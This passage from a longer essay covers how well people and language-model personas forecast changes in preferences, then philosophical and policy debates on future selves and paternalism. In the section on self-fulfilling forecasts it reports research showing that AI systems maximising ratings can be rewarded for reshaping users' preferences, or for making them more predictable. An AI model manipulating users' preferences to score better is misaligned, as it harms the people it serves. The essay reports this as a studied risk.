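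Jia and colleagues built each persona from a person's answers to one set of questions and tested it on the person's later answers to different questions, so the study does not measure how well personas predict change. Suppose a man lost his trust in politicians between 2022 and 2023. His persona might include what he once said about taxes but not how much he trusted politicians in 2022. If it wrongly predicts that he trusts them, the error could come from missing the change or from lacking his earlier view. Jia and colleagues also did not ask people for their own forecasts. But the panel repeats its regular questionnaires, so researchers could give personas the earlier answer to the same question and count how often their predictions are more accurate than repeating that answer.

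The pattern of errors suggests that the personas would do poorly at this. They did best on questions that most people answer alike and for people whose answers followed a common pattern, and worst for unusual people. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), which compared 31 models with 30 people, found that the models made people look too similar. On a question about disliking change, one model answered 2 in 552 of 560 attempts, including all 20 for a woman who had answered 4, the strongest dislike in the group. When the models did distinguish between people, they mostly predicted that anyone who said the changes had little relevance to them disliked change.

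Other personas change their answers too often. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) used data from people who answered the same questions twice, ten days apart. Their answers crossed the scale's midpoint in 8.1% of cases. Answers from existing kinds of persona built on one language model crossed it in 14.9 to 18.1% of cases, so a researcher who surveyed those personas twice would find changes of opinion that never happened. A new design lowered the rate to 7.4%, which makes the personas about as consistent as people but does not necessarily mean they predict people's answers accurately.

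### A panel that recorded people's forecasts

*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) provides the most suitable data for comparing models fairly with people's own forecasts. The study followed 160 people for 13 weeks and surveyed them seven times, about every two weeks. Each time, participants rated 52 everyday preferences on a seven-point scale, on subjects such as spicy food, crowds, planning and risk. They also forecast what their ratings would be at each later survey. Participants also described a new experience they had planned for the next two weeks, chose six of their preferences that it might affect, and rated those before and after the experience.

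The researchers counted an event as changing someone's preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points. By this definition, 17.5% of 470 events changed preferences (95% confidence interval 13.2 to 21.9%). That share rises to 45.7% if the threshold is two points and falls to 6.6% if it is four.

Some of these changes may not be real, or may not be due to the event. Li and colleagues left delayed and cancelled events out of the estimate, so it has no comparison with people whose plans fell through. If each rating independently had a 13% chance of jumping by three points for reasons unrelated to the event, such as carelessness, about 18% of events would meet the definition by chance, with an average of 2.2 ratings moving in each. The actual average was 2.6, so ratings moved together somewhat more than they would if the jumps were independent. The event could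 have caused this, but someone who rushed through one survey would also shift several ratings at once.

The sample is also narrow. All but one or two of the participants were under 40, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. People who rate things for a living may answer more consistently or more mechanically than others.

Li and colleagues used the ratings to design a test for language models and did not analyse the participants' forecasts. Nobody else appears to have published an analysis of the forecasts by early December 2026, a few weeks after the paper came out. Li and colleagues suggest using the data to test for projection bias, which would make people's forecasts flatter than their later ratings. Noise would produce the same pattern, so it would be more informative to check whether the forecasts beat the no-change baseline and got the direction of change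 right.

Researchers could add a language model to the same comparison by giving it each participant's earlier ratings and a description of the planned event. The released data include all the necessary answers. However, the comparison would cover only three months and would provide little evidence about how well a model could predict what a surgical trainee will value at 40.

### Noticing that someone has changed

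*HorizonBench* tests a related ability of language models, to work out from months of conversation what a user wants now. It contains 4,245 multiple-choice questions about 360 simulated users. One user, who runs a restaurant, at first likes to be comforted with stories. After a fire and other events, she prefers step-by-step plans, but she does not say so at the time. Later she is nervous about a radio debate and asks for encouragement. The model must choose among five replies, one of which is the kind of story she used to like.

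Claude Opus 4.5 did best of the 25 models in the main test, answering 52.8% of the questions correctly. Ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. This was possible because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the conversations, which removed questions with an obvious answer.

When the models were wrong, they chose the outdated preference 29.2% of the time on average, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly over the four wrong replies. They were also less accurate about preferences that had changed (25.1%) than about those that had not (27.9%). Both effects were small but appeared in all 25 models. The models still got nearly three-quarters of the unchanged preferences wrong, so they have a more basic difficulty than failing to notice change.

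Li and colleagues also tested two newer models on 200 questions about changed preferences:

| What the model received | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| All the conversations | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations and a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

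Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help, so trouble finding the right passage in a long history was not the models' main problem. Adding a sentence that stated the new preference helped a good deal, which suggests that they often failed to infer it from the event. But even with that sentence, GPT-6 Astra got half the questions wrong, so it must also have had trouble judging which reply suited the preference, or have given too much weight to other things the user had said.

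People can usually infer a user's new preference from her earlier one and what she said about an event. In a check on 60 questions, three annotators used this information to choose the new preference from five options, and the majority's choice matched the intended answer 87% of the time. Their task was easier than the models' because they chose between short descriptions of preferences rather than full replies.

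These scores can't be compared with people's forecasts of their own preferences. The users are fictional, and a language model generated both the events and the preferences that followed. The human panel determined how often preferences changed and by how much, but not which event leads to which preference. A model therefore scores well if its answers match the generator's account of how a fire, for example, changes someone, but real people may react differently. The change has also already happened by the time the model answers, so the model has to detect it rather than predict it.

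### Forecasting the values of groups

Predicting how a group's values will change might be easier, because individual quirks partly cancel out. Pi, Miao and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Beyond Static Snapshots*, using the World Values Survey, which questions people in many countries every few years. They divided respondents by sex, age, education and income into 28 groups in China and 23 in the United States, and took the most common answer in each group as that group's view. They trained language models on how answers changed between the survey's fifth and sixth waves, then had the models predict answers in the seventh, which took place in 2017 in the United States and 2018 in China.

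An exact answer earns full marks, and a near miss on a rating scale earns partial credit. For the Chinese groups, one model scored 59.8% when given only the group's description. It scored 71.2% after training and with the group's previous answer, and 81.8% when also given information about major events. The best model for the American groups scored 54.1%, 76.1% and 80.2% under the same three conditions.

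These gains do not show that the models predicted change. The models were given the previous answer and could have gotten much of their score by copying it, but the main comparison leaves out the no-change baseline. The events are a more serious problem, because many took place between the sixth and seventh waves, and nobody forecasting at the time of the sixth could have known about them. The language models are also newer than the seventh wave, so their training text may include some of its findings.

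Even a good group forecast could only show a young American how views in her group are likely to shift, not whether her own will shift with them. The survey samples different people each time, so it doesn't track how each person changes. A group's most common answer can switch when a few people change their minds, or stay the same while many change in opposite directions.

### Forecasts that cause what they predict

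A forecast of someone's preferences can come true because somebody acts on it. Suppose a music service predicts that a woman who likes rock will come to prefer jazz, and starts playing her mostly jazz. A year later she prefers jazz. The forecast counts as correct, but she might still have preferred rock if the service hadn't acted on the forecast. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), which reviews research on changing preferences, reports that acting on a preference can alter it, most often when the preference was weak or uncertain to begin with. Someone new to a kind of music, or a career, is therefore especially open to this influence.

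Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied the problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In their mathematical model of an AI system's task, the value of each action depends partly on the user's current preferences, which the system's actions can change. In the usual model, a fixed function gives the value of each action.

In an invented example, a woman rates rock music at 6 each week, so ten weeks of it total 60. She rates jazz at 4 for the first four weeks, then gets used to it and rates it at 9 for the remaining six, for a total of 70. A service designed to maximize her total ratings will play jazz, even though ten weeks of jazz would total only 40 by her original tastes. The service gets the higher total by changing what she likes, whether or not she would have agreed to that beforehand.

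Carroll and colleagues showed that methods that assume fixed preferences can reward a system for influencing users in ways they do not want. They also compared eight definitions of serving someone whose preferences change, and found that each either allowed unwanted influence or made the system too cautious. Rewarding a system for accurate forecasts carries a similar risk if the system also chooses what a person sees, because it can become more accurate by making that person more predictable.

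People's immediate ratings of a system's advice may also differ from what they think after acting on it. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, had eight people rate chatbot conversations immediately and rate some of them again after a related event, such as booking a trip. When people revised how much they trusted an answer, they usually trusted it less. With so few participants, this shows only that the two ratings can differ.

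People's own forecasts can be self-fulfilling too. A couple who say they will have a child within three years are also stating a plan, and the plan is one reason the child arrives. This gives people an advantage over a model in predicting births, but the advantage has little to do with foresight. Participants in the 13-week panel may have had a similar advantage. They named six preferences that a planned event might affect, and may then have reported changes partly because they expected them.

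Stating a forecast does not always change what people do. In a voting experiment summarised by J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, asking people to predict whether they would vote made no difference to turnout, whatever their voting history.

Researchers can prevent a model's forecast from influencing people by keeping it secret until those people have given their later answers. A service that already acts on its forecasts can measure the effect of doing so by ignoring a random selection of them. Suppose it predicts that 200 rock fans will come to prefer jazz, plays more jazz to 100 of them and changes nothing for the rest. If 60 of the first group and 35 of the second prefer jazz a year later, the forecast was right for 35% of the people whose music the service didn't change, and playing more jazz raised that share by 25 percentage points in the other group.

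## How much weight present wishes should carry

People who accurately predicted a change in their preferences would still have to decide what to do about it. Suppose the surgical trainee knew for certain that at 40 she would care more about time with her family than about achievement. She would still have to choose whether to plan for those later priorities or for what matters to her now. All the evidence so far concerns whether people are right about what they will want. It can't settle whether the later want should prevail, and neither could any other panel study or model, because that is a question about values.

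How much the second question matters depends on the wish. Someone who buys a pastry for tomorrow wants it only if she will enjoy it then, so if her tastes change, she has made a mistake by her own standards. Other wishes don't depend on what the person will want later. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who as a young man wanted above all to be a poet, whether or not he would still want it later. Years later, when the desire had gone, he asked whether it still gave him a reason to write poems.

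Philosophers also ask whether reasons a person will have later already count now. Parfit objected that theories that derive reasons from desires can't explain why future reasons should have authority in the present. Shemmer, in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, thinks Parfit was only partly right, because future reasons have this authority only sometimes.

### The Russian nobleman

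Parfit's best-known example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), concerns a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years. He means to give the land to the peasants but expects his ideals to fade, so he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke. He tells her, "I regard my ideals as essential to me," and makes her promise not to revoke the document even if he later asks her to, which he does in middle age.

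The young man's forecast was correct. Evidence that people change more than they expect would only have made him more determined to sign.

Parfit thinks the wife should refuse. In his view, a person stays the same person over time through a chain of psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and character traits. When these connections are weak enough, we can speak of an earlier and a later self almost as if they were two people. Only the person who received a promise can release someone from it. The wife made hers to the young socialist, so the middle-aged landowner can't release her.

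Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, objects that this argument also works against the young man. If the landowner is a different self, the young socialist had no right to give away the landowner's inheritance, since on Parfit's account people can bind only themselves. Twenty years will have changed the wife too, so perhaps her promise no longer binds her. And if the landowner still has many of the young man's memories and traits, he should keep some right to release her. The objection is strong because Parfit needs the two selves to be close enough for the younger to bind the older, but too distant for the older to cancel the promise.

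A later wish may also be temporary. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion. On his deathbed he is terrified and wants a priest. Brenda, also an atheist, is so moved by a statue in the Vatican that she returns to it every day of her trip and comes to believe in God. On the way home she is fatally injured in a car accident, and she too asks for a priest. Pettigrew thinks Brenda's values have changed, but that Bill still holds his old values and is tempted to act against them out of fear.

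Evidence can help tell these cases apart, for example by showing how long such changes usually last. The patients who wanted less treatment soon after a hospital stay, and more again later, were probably closer to Bill than to Brenda. But evidence that a change is lasting does not show that the new values should override the old ones.

### Choosing an experience one cannot imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some choices make it impossible to predict one's future preferences. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"* (Paul, 2019), she defines a transformative experience as one that teaches a person what something is like, which she could not have learned otherwise, and also changes what she cares about most. Paul's imaginary example is becoming a vampire, and her main real example is having a first child.

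Paul concludes that a childless woman can't rationally decide whether to have a child in the way people usually think they should, by imagining each possible life and comparing them. She can't know what being a parent will be like for her, so she can't judge how good that life would be. She also can't simply rely on her present values, because having the child may change them. Paul thinks no amount of careful imagining could solve this problem, which makes it more fundamental than the impact bias.

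Several philosophers reply that the woman doesn't need to know what parenthood is like, only how much she is likely to value it. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, argue that people can estimate this beforehand, and Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that they can rely on what others tell them. Pettigrew gives an example in which 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If the woman has no reason to think she differs from them, her expected value is 0.1 × 10 + 0.6 × 3 − 0.3 × 12, or −0.8. If she values staying childless at 0, she should not have a child. If instead 70% of parents valued it at 3 and only 20% at −12, her expected value would be 0.7 and she should have one.

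This method needs good data about similar people. Another philosopher, Sarah Moss, objects that such percentages don't give the woman knowledge about herself, because she belongs to many groups whose members may value parenthood differently. Her objection is a reason for caution, but people often have to decide without such knowledge, and even one stranger's rating helped the women in the speed-dating study.

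Paul accepts that a woman deciding whether to have a child can use other people's reports to help her pick the option most likely to make her happy. But in *Reply to Symposiasts* (2019), Paul objects that those reports come from people whom the experience has already changed. She notes that people seem very content after a frontal lobotomy, but that their contentment is not a reason to have one. Similarly, a parent's happiness is evidence about the person the woman would become, and she may not now want to become that person. Paul suggests that the woman ask herself whether she wants to discover that new life. She may reasonably refuse even if she would be happier as a parent.

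Pettigrew doubts that this solves the problem, because the woman would have to ignore everything else she values about the two lives. He also thinks a choice based on statistics can be authentically the woman's own, despite Paul's worry, because she consults other parents to learn about her own future values. He seems right that their reports are evidence of what she will later want. Paul's stronger argument is that this evidence doesn't oblige the woman to want it now. The lobotomy is an extreme example, however, because it damages the patient's judgement, which is a separate reason to distrust the contentment that follows.

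### Combining past, present and future selves

Pettigrew's own proposal is a compromise between present and later wishes. He treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, on whose behalf the present self decides. The value of an option *a* is

*V*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*s*) × (*w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*U*ₙ)

Here *s* is a possible outcome of choosing *a*, and *P*(*s*) is how likely the person now thinks it is. *U*₁ to *U*ₙ are the utilities that her selves at different times give to that outcome, and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ are the weights she gives those selves, which add up to 1. The sum covers every possible outcome. She uses only her present beliefs because they should already reflect everything she knows. But if she used only her present utilities, her other selves could complain that she had ignored what they wanted.

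In one of Pettigrew's examples, Aneri is choosing between working as a conservation officer and joining the police. Conservation work would suit her present values and not change them. Police work would frustrate her at first, but she expects it to make her value conformity more, and then she would enjoy it. Suppose conservation work is worth 6 to all her selves, and police work is worth 2 to her past and present selves and 18 to her future self. If her future self has weight *w*, police work is worth 2(1 − *w*) + 18*w*, which is more than conservation work if *w* is above 1/4.

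Now suppose Aneri mispredicts how much she will come to like police work. With strong projection bias, she might predict a utility of 10, halfway between her present and future utilities. If she expects no change, she will predict 2. The table shows how much police work would seem to be worth in each case, compared with 6 for conservation.

| Weight on future self | Correct forecast (18) | Half the change foreseen (10) | No change foreseen (2) |
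|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 0.4 | 8.4 | 5.2 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 11.6 | 6.8 | 2 |

With a weight of 0.4, Aneri should join the police, but if she foresaw only half the change, she would choose conservation. With a weight of 0.6, she would choose correctly despite that error. With a weight of 0.2, she should choose conservation, and the error wouldn't change her choice. A better forecast could correct the error, but it wouldn't determine which weight she should use.

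These sums also assume that Aneri's present and future selves measure utility on the same scale. If police work made her score more generously, the 18 might be inflated.

Pettigrew thinks rationality leaves people largely free to decide how much weight to give their past, present and future selves, but he suggests that a person might give more to selves who share more of her memories, beliefs and values, and to past selves whose sacrifices now benefit her. He favours giving more weight to selves with similar values partly because equal weights could make it too easy to abandon one's principles. With equal weights, someone living under an oppressive regime might do best by learning to approve of it, even if she could instead have made it slightly less oppressive.

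If Aneri's future selves should count for more the more they resemble her present self, underestimating how much she will change leads her to make two errors that partly offset each other. She underestimates how much she will enjoy police work, but she also gives too much weight to the self who will enjoy it.

Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew's Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that the freedom to set the weights means the theory offers little practical guidance. In another of Pettigrew's examples, Fernando can bind himself now to giving 10% of his pension to charity, although he knows he will want to keep the money when he retires. Pettigrew thinks he should bind himself, because his future values are far from his present ones. Burri imagines Fernanda, who would like to spend the money on quirky portraits but knows she will later prefer to give it to charity. By the same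 reasoning, she should bind herself now to buying the portraits.

Burri thinks Fernanda could reasonably give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew's theory allows this, but it would allow many other considerations too, so she can't use it to decide what to do. We can reverse the nobleman's case in the same way. If a young miser feared becoming generous and made his wife promise to block any gift of land, her keeping that promise would be much harder to defend. Some of our sympathy for the young socialist probably comes from approving of his cause.

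The theory is more useful when the choice does not depend on an exact weight. Aneri only has to decide whether her future self deserves more than a quarter of the total weight, and she may be confident of the answer.

### "I'll be glad I did it"

People often justify a choice by predicting that they will be glad of it. Harman (2009) argues in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning* that this can be a bad reason even when the prediction is correct. She compares skipping the cinema to work on a paper with having a child at 14. A girl who has a baby at that age will probably love the child and be glad she had it, but Harman thinks a 14-year-old should still wait until she is older.

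The girl's reasoning seems to rely on what Harman calls Reflection for Desires. Under this principle, if a person can reasonably expect to have a reasonable preference later, when she will be no worse informed and no worse a judge of what matters, she should have that preference now. Harman thinks the principle is false because a preference can be reasonable at one time and unreasonable at another. The mother's love for her child makes it reasonable for her to be glad the child exists, even if her life would have gone better had she waited. Before she conceives, there is no child for her to love, so she doesn't yet have that reason.

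The girl would also be glad if she waited and had a different child at 25, so she can't use her predicted gladness to tell which choice is better. Comparing how glad each choice would make her doesn't help either. Harman imagines a mother of four who can barely manage and who knows that a fifth child would make the whole family considerably worse off. The mother should stop at four, even though she would be intensely glad of a fifth child if she had one, and less intensely glad of having wisely stopped.

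Harman's most disputed example is a couple who decide against a cochlear implant for their deaf baby because they expect to love the deaf adult their child becomes. She thinks they could reasonably be glad later, but that this doesn't justify the decision. Her conclusion that they should choose the implant also depends on her claim that deafness is a significant disadvantage, which many deaf people reject.

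Harman thinks predicted gladness is often a good guide. For example, a writer may expect to be glad she worked on a paper because working on it is the better choice. Predicted gladness is a poor guide when it would come from misleading evidence or from an attachment that the choice itself created. A low rate of regret among parents is therefore weak evidence that having children was the better choice for them. Pettigrew similarly notes that people may approve of having been steered into a decision only because the decision changed their values.

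Pettigrew goes further and argues that reasoning from future gladness always makes the wrong comparison. Suppose a café offers two desserts, each served with a pill. The lemon sorbet comes with a pill that makes people love sorbet and love chocolate ice cream even more. The chocolate ice cream comes with a pill that makes them hate both, but chocolate slightly less. People who choose the chocolate will be glad they didn't get the sorbet, and people who choose the sorbet will wish they had the chocolate. The sorbet is still obviously the better choice, because people who choose it will love what they eat. Pettigrew concludes that people should compare how much they would value each outcome if they had chosen it. His example shows that gladness can mislead, but it doesn't refute Harman's claim that gladness is usually a sign of a good choice.

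### Big decisions and open options

Edna Ullmann-Margalit, who wrote about choices like these before Paul, doubted that ordinary decision theory could handle them. In *Big Decisions* (2006), she compares it to Newtonian physics, which works for medium-sized objects but not for atoms or galaxies. In an earlier summary, *Opting*, she uses "opting" to mean making a large personal choice that transforms the person who makes it. She contrasts it with converting and with drifting, in which people end up somewhere new without having made a big decision. If she is right, a surgical trainee shouldn't expect a calculation to settle whether to become a surgeon. The trainee should also notice if she is drifting, perhaps by renewing her contract every year without asking whether she wants that career.

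People who are unsure what they will want in the future often keep their options open. *We change more than we expect*, an article from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, says readers will probably change more than they think over the next decade. If so, flexibility seems sensible, but its value depends on what the person gives up to keep it and what they would learn by waiting.

Suppose surgery is worth 10 to the trainee if she goes on enjoying it and 4 if she doesn't, and general practice is worth 7 either way. If the chances are even, both careers have an expected value of 7. If she could find out from a temporary hospital post whether she would go on enjoying surgery, the expected value would rise to 8.5, because she could then choose the better career. She should take the post if she would lose less than 1.5 from the delay. If she has only a 10% chance of losing interest,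 choosing surgery now is worth 9.4 and waiting is worth 9.7, so she should give up no more than 0.3 to wait. Someone who overestimates how likely she is to change can therefore give up too much to keep her options open. If she would learn nothing about her later wants from the post, it isn't worth any delay.

People who wait can lose income and experience, and some options disappear. A woman who waits until her forties to find out whether she wants children may no longer be able to have them. People may also be less satisfied with choices they can still reverse, as the students with the posters were. And if Paul is right, people can't learn by waiting what parenthood would be like for them, and they can't try it once and then give it up, as they could with an unfamiliar food.

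Keeping an option open also leaves the decision to the later self. That suits the trainee if she wants to be a surgeon only as long as she enjoys it. The nobleman signed his document because he did not want his later self to decide. If he had kept his options open, the peasants would not have got the land.

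## Whether forecasting errors justify restricting choice

The nobleman wanted to restrict only his own later choices, but governments and doctors sometimes restrict other people's, partly because people are bad at predicting what they will want. This is paternalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* defines as interfering with people against their will on the ground that it will make them better off or protect them from harm.

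Anyone who defends paternalism by pointing to forecasting errors needs four premises: that people misjudge what they will want in predictable ways, that these mistakes harm them, that someone else can tell when a person is making one, and that stepping in does less harm than leaving the person alone.

### Predictable errors and the harm they do

Some errors have a predictable direction. People usually overestimate how long a rejection will upset them and how often they will go to the gym. Other errors have no known direction for a particular person. Even if people do change more than they expect, an official can't tell whether a woman of 27 will come to want children or become surer that she doesn't. Errors also vary in size. Gym members foresaw about a third of their present bias and payday borrowers foresaw most of theirs, so a rule that suits gyms may be wrong for loans.

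A mistaken forecast does harm only if it leads to a worse choice. *Optimal taxes for sin goods* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2005) works out the harm for potato chips. Suppose a bag costs $1 and does $2 worth of damage to the buyer's health later. She should buy it only if eating it is worth more than $3 to her. If she gives later harm only 90% of its proper weight (*β* = 0.9), she counts the damage as $1.80 and wrongly buys bags that are worth between $2.80 and $3 to her. Each mistake costs her at most 20 cents, but she may make it every week.

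A tax of 10 cents changes what two kinds of people buy. Someone without present bias gives up bags worth between $3 and $3.10, and loses at most 10 cents on each. Someone with a *β* of 0.9 gives up bags worth between $2.70 and $2.79, and gains at least 21 cents on each. A small tax therefore helps people who make the mistake much more than it harms people who don't. If a share *φ* of buyers have the same *β* below 1, the rest have no bias and tastes are evenly spread, the best tax is

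*t* = *φβ*(1 − *β*)(*c* + *p*) / (1 − *φ* + *φβ*²)

where *c* is the health cost and *p* the price. In this example the tax is 33 cents if everyone has the bias, 15 cents if half do and 6 cents if a fifth do. O'Donoghue and Rabin would return the revenue equally to everyone. People with self-control would probably come out ahead, because they buy fewer chips and so pay less tax. People with present bias could end up worse off if they kept buying.

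### What an outsider would have to know

O'Donoghue and Rabin offer these figures only as illustrations. To set a real tax, officials would have to know how *β*, tastes and health risks vary across the population. In *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009), Rizzo and Whitman argue that officials lack this knowledge and are unlikely to get it. Officials would also need to know which of a person's conflicting preferences are the true ones, how her biases affect one another and what she already does to control them.

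Rizzo and Whitman give the example of a worker who tends to drink away his wages and so takes a route home that avoids the bar. An official who saw only the drinking might correct a problem that the man was already dealing with. Help from outside may also replace people's own efforts. In one experiment they describe, students offered an unpaid test at one in the morning persuaded themselves that it was important, while students offered $20 to take it did not. Rizzo and Whitman add that people who exercise less self-control in one part of life eventually have less of it in others, but psychologists have often failed to replicate the kind of experiment behind this claim.

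Rizzo and Whitman's argument is stronger against finely adjusted policies than against small taxes, which cost little to people who are not making a mistake. They also accept that outsiders can offer people more ways to control themselves and see whether people use them. The gym members who valued an incentive at more than they expected to earn from it gave this kind of evidence.

Officials and experts also make mistakes. The experts in the payday study thought borrowers' forecasts were much less accurate than they were. In a book quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2020), Rizzo and Whitman write that policymakers presumably share the biases they hope to correct. That is only partly true, because an official deciding about someone else's chips isn't hungry for them, and students predicted their peers' behavior more realistically than their own. But outsiders lack private knowledge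 of the person they are deciding for.

John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* that when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". He thought majorities judge other people's lives by their own tastes. Governments can also intervene too little. In a theoretical model from *The Political Economy of Sin Taxes* (Haavio and Kotakorpi, 2007), voting usually produces lower taxes on harmful goods than would be best for society.

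### Whether a known mistake is enough

The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that even if officials know someone is making a mistake, the criminal law may stop her from harming herself only if her choice is not voluntary enough. Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that, on Feinberg's view, a choice is less voluntary if it rests on a factual mistake, bad reasoning or an emotional state that prevents clear thinking. The larger and less reversible the possible harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be.

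Philosophers call this soft paternalism and illustrate it with Mill's example of a man about to cross a damaged bridge. If there is no way to warn him, a bystander may hold him back to find out whether he knows the danger. If he knows and still wants to cross, a soft paternalist must let him, while a hard paternalist might stop him anyway.

The high-school students who wrongly expected to give up smoking made a factual mistake about their future, so a soft paternalist has some reason to stop them from smoking. But Arneson also describes young adults who take up smoking because it suits their self-image, although they know that older smokers tend to regret it. They have made no mistake about the future, and Feinberg would leave them alone because he gives the present self authority over later ones.

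Arneson thinks this view is too rigid. Requiring drivers to wear seat belts may save them from an enormous loss, and it restricts them far less than dictating their religion would. He says that refusing ever to weigh such a loss against a slight restriction is like fanaticism.

In *Against Autonomy*, Conly goes much further than Feinberg. She wants governments to ban cigarettes and trans fats, limit restaurant portions and personal debt, and make people save more. In her view, letting someone smoke is like letting him drink antifreeze when he thinks it is a sports drink and won't believe otherwise. She doubts that anyone can draw a clear line between informed and uninformed choices. A motorcyclist may know the risk of riding without a helmet but fail to imagine life after a serious injury. She would therefore weigh each law's benefits against its drawbacks.

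The antifreeze comparison is weak because some people want to smoke, but nobody wants to drink antifreeze. Conly also argues that education and high prices have not worked well enough, because about 20% of American adults smoked when she wrote. The rate has since fallen a good deal without a ban.

In *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden doubts that people have consistent preferences for officials to discover. He would judge policies by how far they let each person satisfy whatever she wants when she chooses. A woman may not know what she will want at 40, but those wants will still be hers, so she has an interest in being able to act on them. Sugden accepts that some people want outside restraint, for example against an addiction, and that markets may not provide it because they also sell ways to escape it. He thinks such cases are exceptional.

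Irreversible choices are difficult for this view. A doctor who refuses to sterilise a woman of 27 takes away an opportunity now, but if he operates, she loses the opportunity to conceive at 37. In his formal work, Sugden gives no value to being able to restrict one's own later opportunities. By that standard, the doctor's refusal is a loss to her only if it leaves her without reliable contraception, because the permanence of sterilisation has no value as an opportunity.

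### When refusal helps on average

Suppose a share *p* of the people who want an irreversible operation would regret it, and each would be worse off by *L* than if a doctor had refused. The others would each be better off by *G*. Refusing everyone prevents an average loss of *pL* but gives up an average gain of (1 − *p*)*G*. Refusal is therefore better on average if

*p* > *G*/(*G* + *L*)

About one fifth of women sterilised at 30 or younger later expressed regret. With *p* at that level, *L* must be more than four times *G*. About 6% of women sterilised after 30 expressed regret, so for them *L* must be more than about 16 times *G*.

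This calculation counts regret as proof of a loss, although some women who regretted the operation were later content again. It adds up different people's gains and losses as if they were on the same scale, and it leaves out any harm in overruling someone. It also assumes that nobody who is refused finds another doctor. Both *G* and *L* depend on what a woman would do if refused. *G* is small, and refusal is easier to defend, if she would be nearly as happy with an implant, but *G* is large if she can't tolerate other methods and might have a child she doesn't want.

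A delay stops some people and lets the rest go ahead. Let *q* be the share of people who would have regretted the operation but don't have it because of the delay, and *b* the same share among people who would not have regretted it. If the delay also costs *c* per applicant in worry or inconvenience, it helps on average when

*pqL* > (1 − *p*)*bG* + *c*

Suppose 20% of patients would regret an operation (*p* = 0.2), with a loss of 20 each (*L*), and the rest would gain 10 each (*G*). Refusing everyone prevents an average loss of 4 per patient but gives up an average gain of 8. A delay that leaves each patient 0.5 worse off and stops a quarter of those who would have regretted the operation prevents an average loss of 1. The delay is worthwhile if it stops fewer than about 6% of the others.

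How many regrets a delay prevents depends on what causes them. A month's delay may help a woman who asked for sterilisation while exhausted by a new baby, but it won't help one whose regret comes from meeting a new partner eight years later.

### Information, defaults and cooling-off periods

Giving people information restricts their choices least, and it made gym members' forecasts more realistic and led payday loan customers to borrow less. Rizzo and Whitman describe a proposal by Christine Jolls and Cass Sunstein to require companies to tell customers true stories about people harmed by a product. A vivid story is meant to offset people's optimism about their own risk, but it could frighten those who were not optimistic to begin with. A fair set of stories about sterilisation would include some about women who regretted being refused.

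Sunstein and Richard Thaler prefer to change what happens when people do nothing. For example, an employer can enrol new staff in a pension plan and let them opt out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such plans have raised savings. Sunstein and Thaler call this approach libertarian paternalism because it removes no options, and they argue that someone has to choose a default anyway. Conly objects that it manipulates people and still lets them choose badly. Some of Sunstein and Thaler's other proposals are more restrictive. They support a model law under which employees could give up protection against dismissal without cause only in return for severance pay of a month's salary per year worked, not for higher wages.

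A cooling-off period can delay a decision, as when a couple must wait a few days to marry after getting a licence. It can also let people reverse one, as when a buyer may return a new car within a few days. Supporters argue that people choose better once excitement or anger has passed. Customers were more likely to return coats they had ordered on cold days, which suggests that people do reverse choices made in a passing state. A right to cancel also lets people who are sure of their choice go ahead, although sellers may charge more to cover returns. But calm people can also mispredict what they will want, as the heroin patients did just after a dose.

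### The 30-day rule for sterilisation

Sterilisation is meant to be permanent, so any cooling-off period has to come before the operation. The US government requires a wait when Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, pays for it. The wait was set at 72 hours in 1976 and extended to 30 days in 1978, according to a presentation published by NAWJ, an association of women judges. Even in an emergency, the patient must already have waited 72 hours. The government meant to protect poor and minority women from coercion, not from their own forecasting errors, but the rule shows how a wait can restrict access. Privately insured women can generally decide on the day of the operation, according to The Hospitalist.

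The Hospitalist also reports that just over half of 334 women who asked to be sterilised immediately after giving birth had the operation. A study cited by The Well News' *Obstetricians Call for Shortening ‘Discriminatory’ Postpartum Sterilization Waiting Period* found that 56% of such requests from publicly insured women went unfulfilled, more than two-thirds of them because of problems with the consent rules. Medical Xpress (2014) explains that some women ask too late, don't have the consent form at delivery or give birth before the waiting period ends.

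Many of these women become pregnant again. The Well News cites a Texas study in which almost half did within a year. Medical Xpress reports an estimate by James Trussell and his colleagues that about 62,000 unfulfilled requests a year lead to 10,000 abortions and 19,000 unintended births. That also implies that nearly half the women become pregnant, which may be an overestimate. *Outcomes for Women Denied Postpartum Tubal Ligation During the Initial COVID-19 Surge* cites a study of high-risk patients in which only 17% became pregnant over 27 months.

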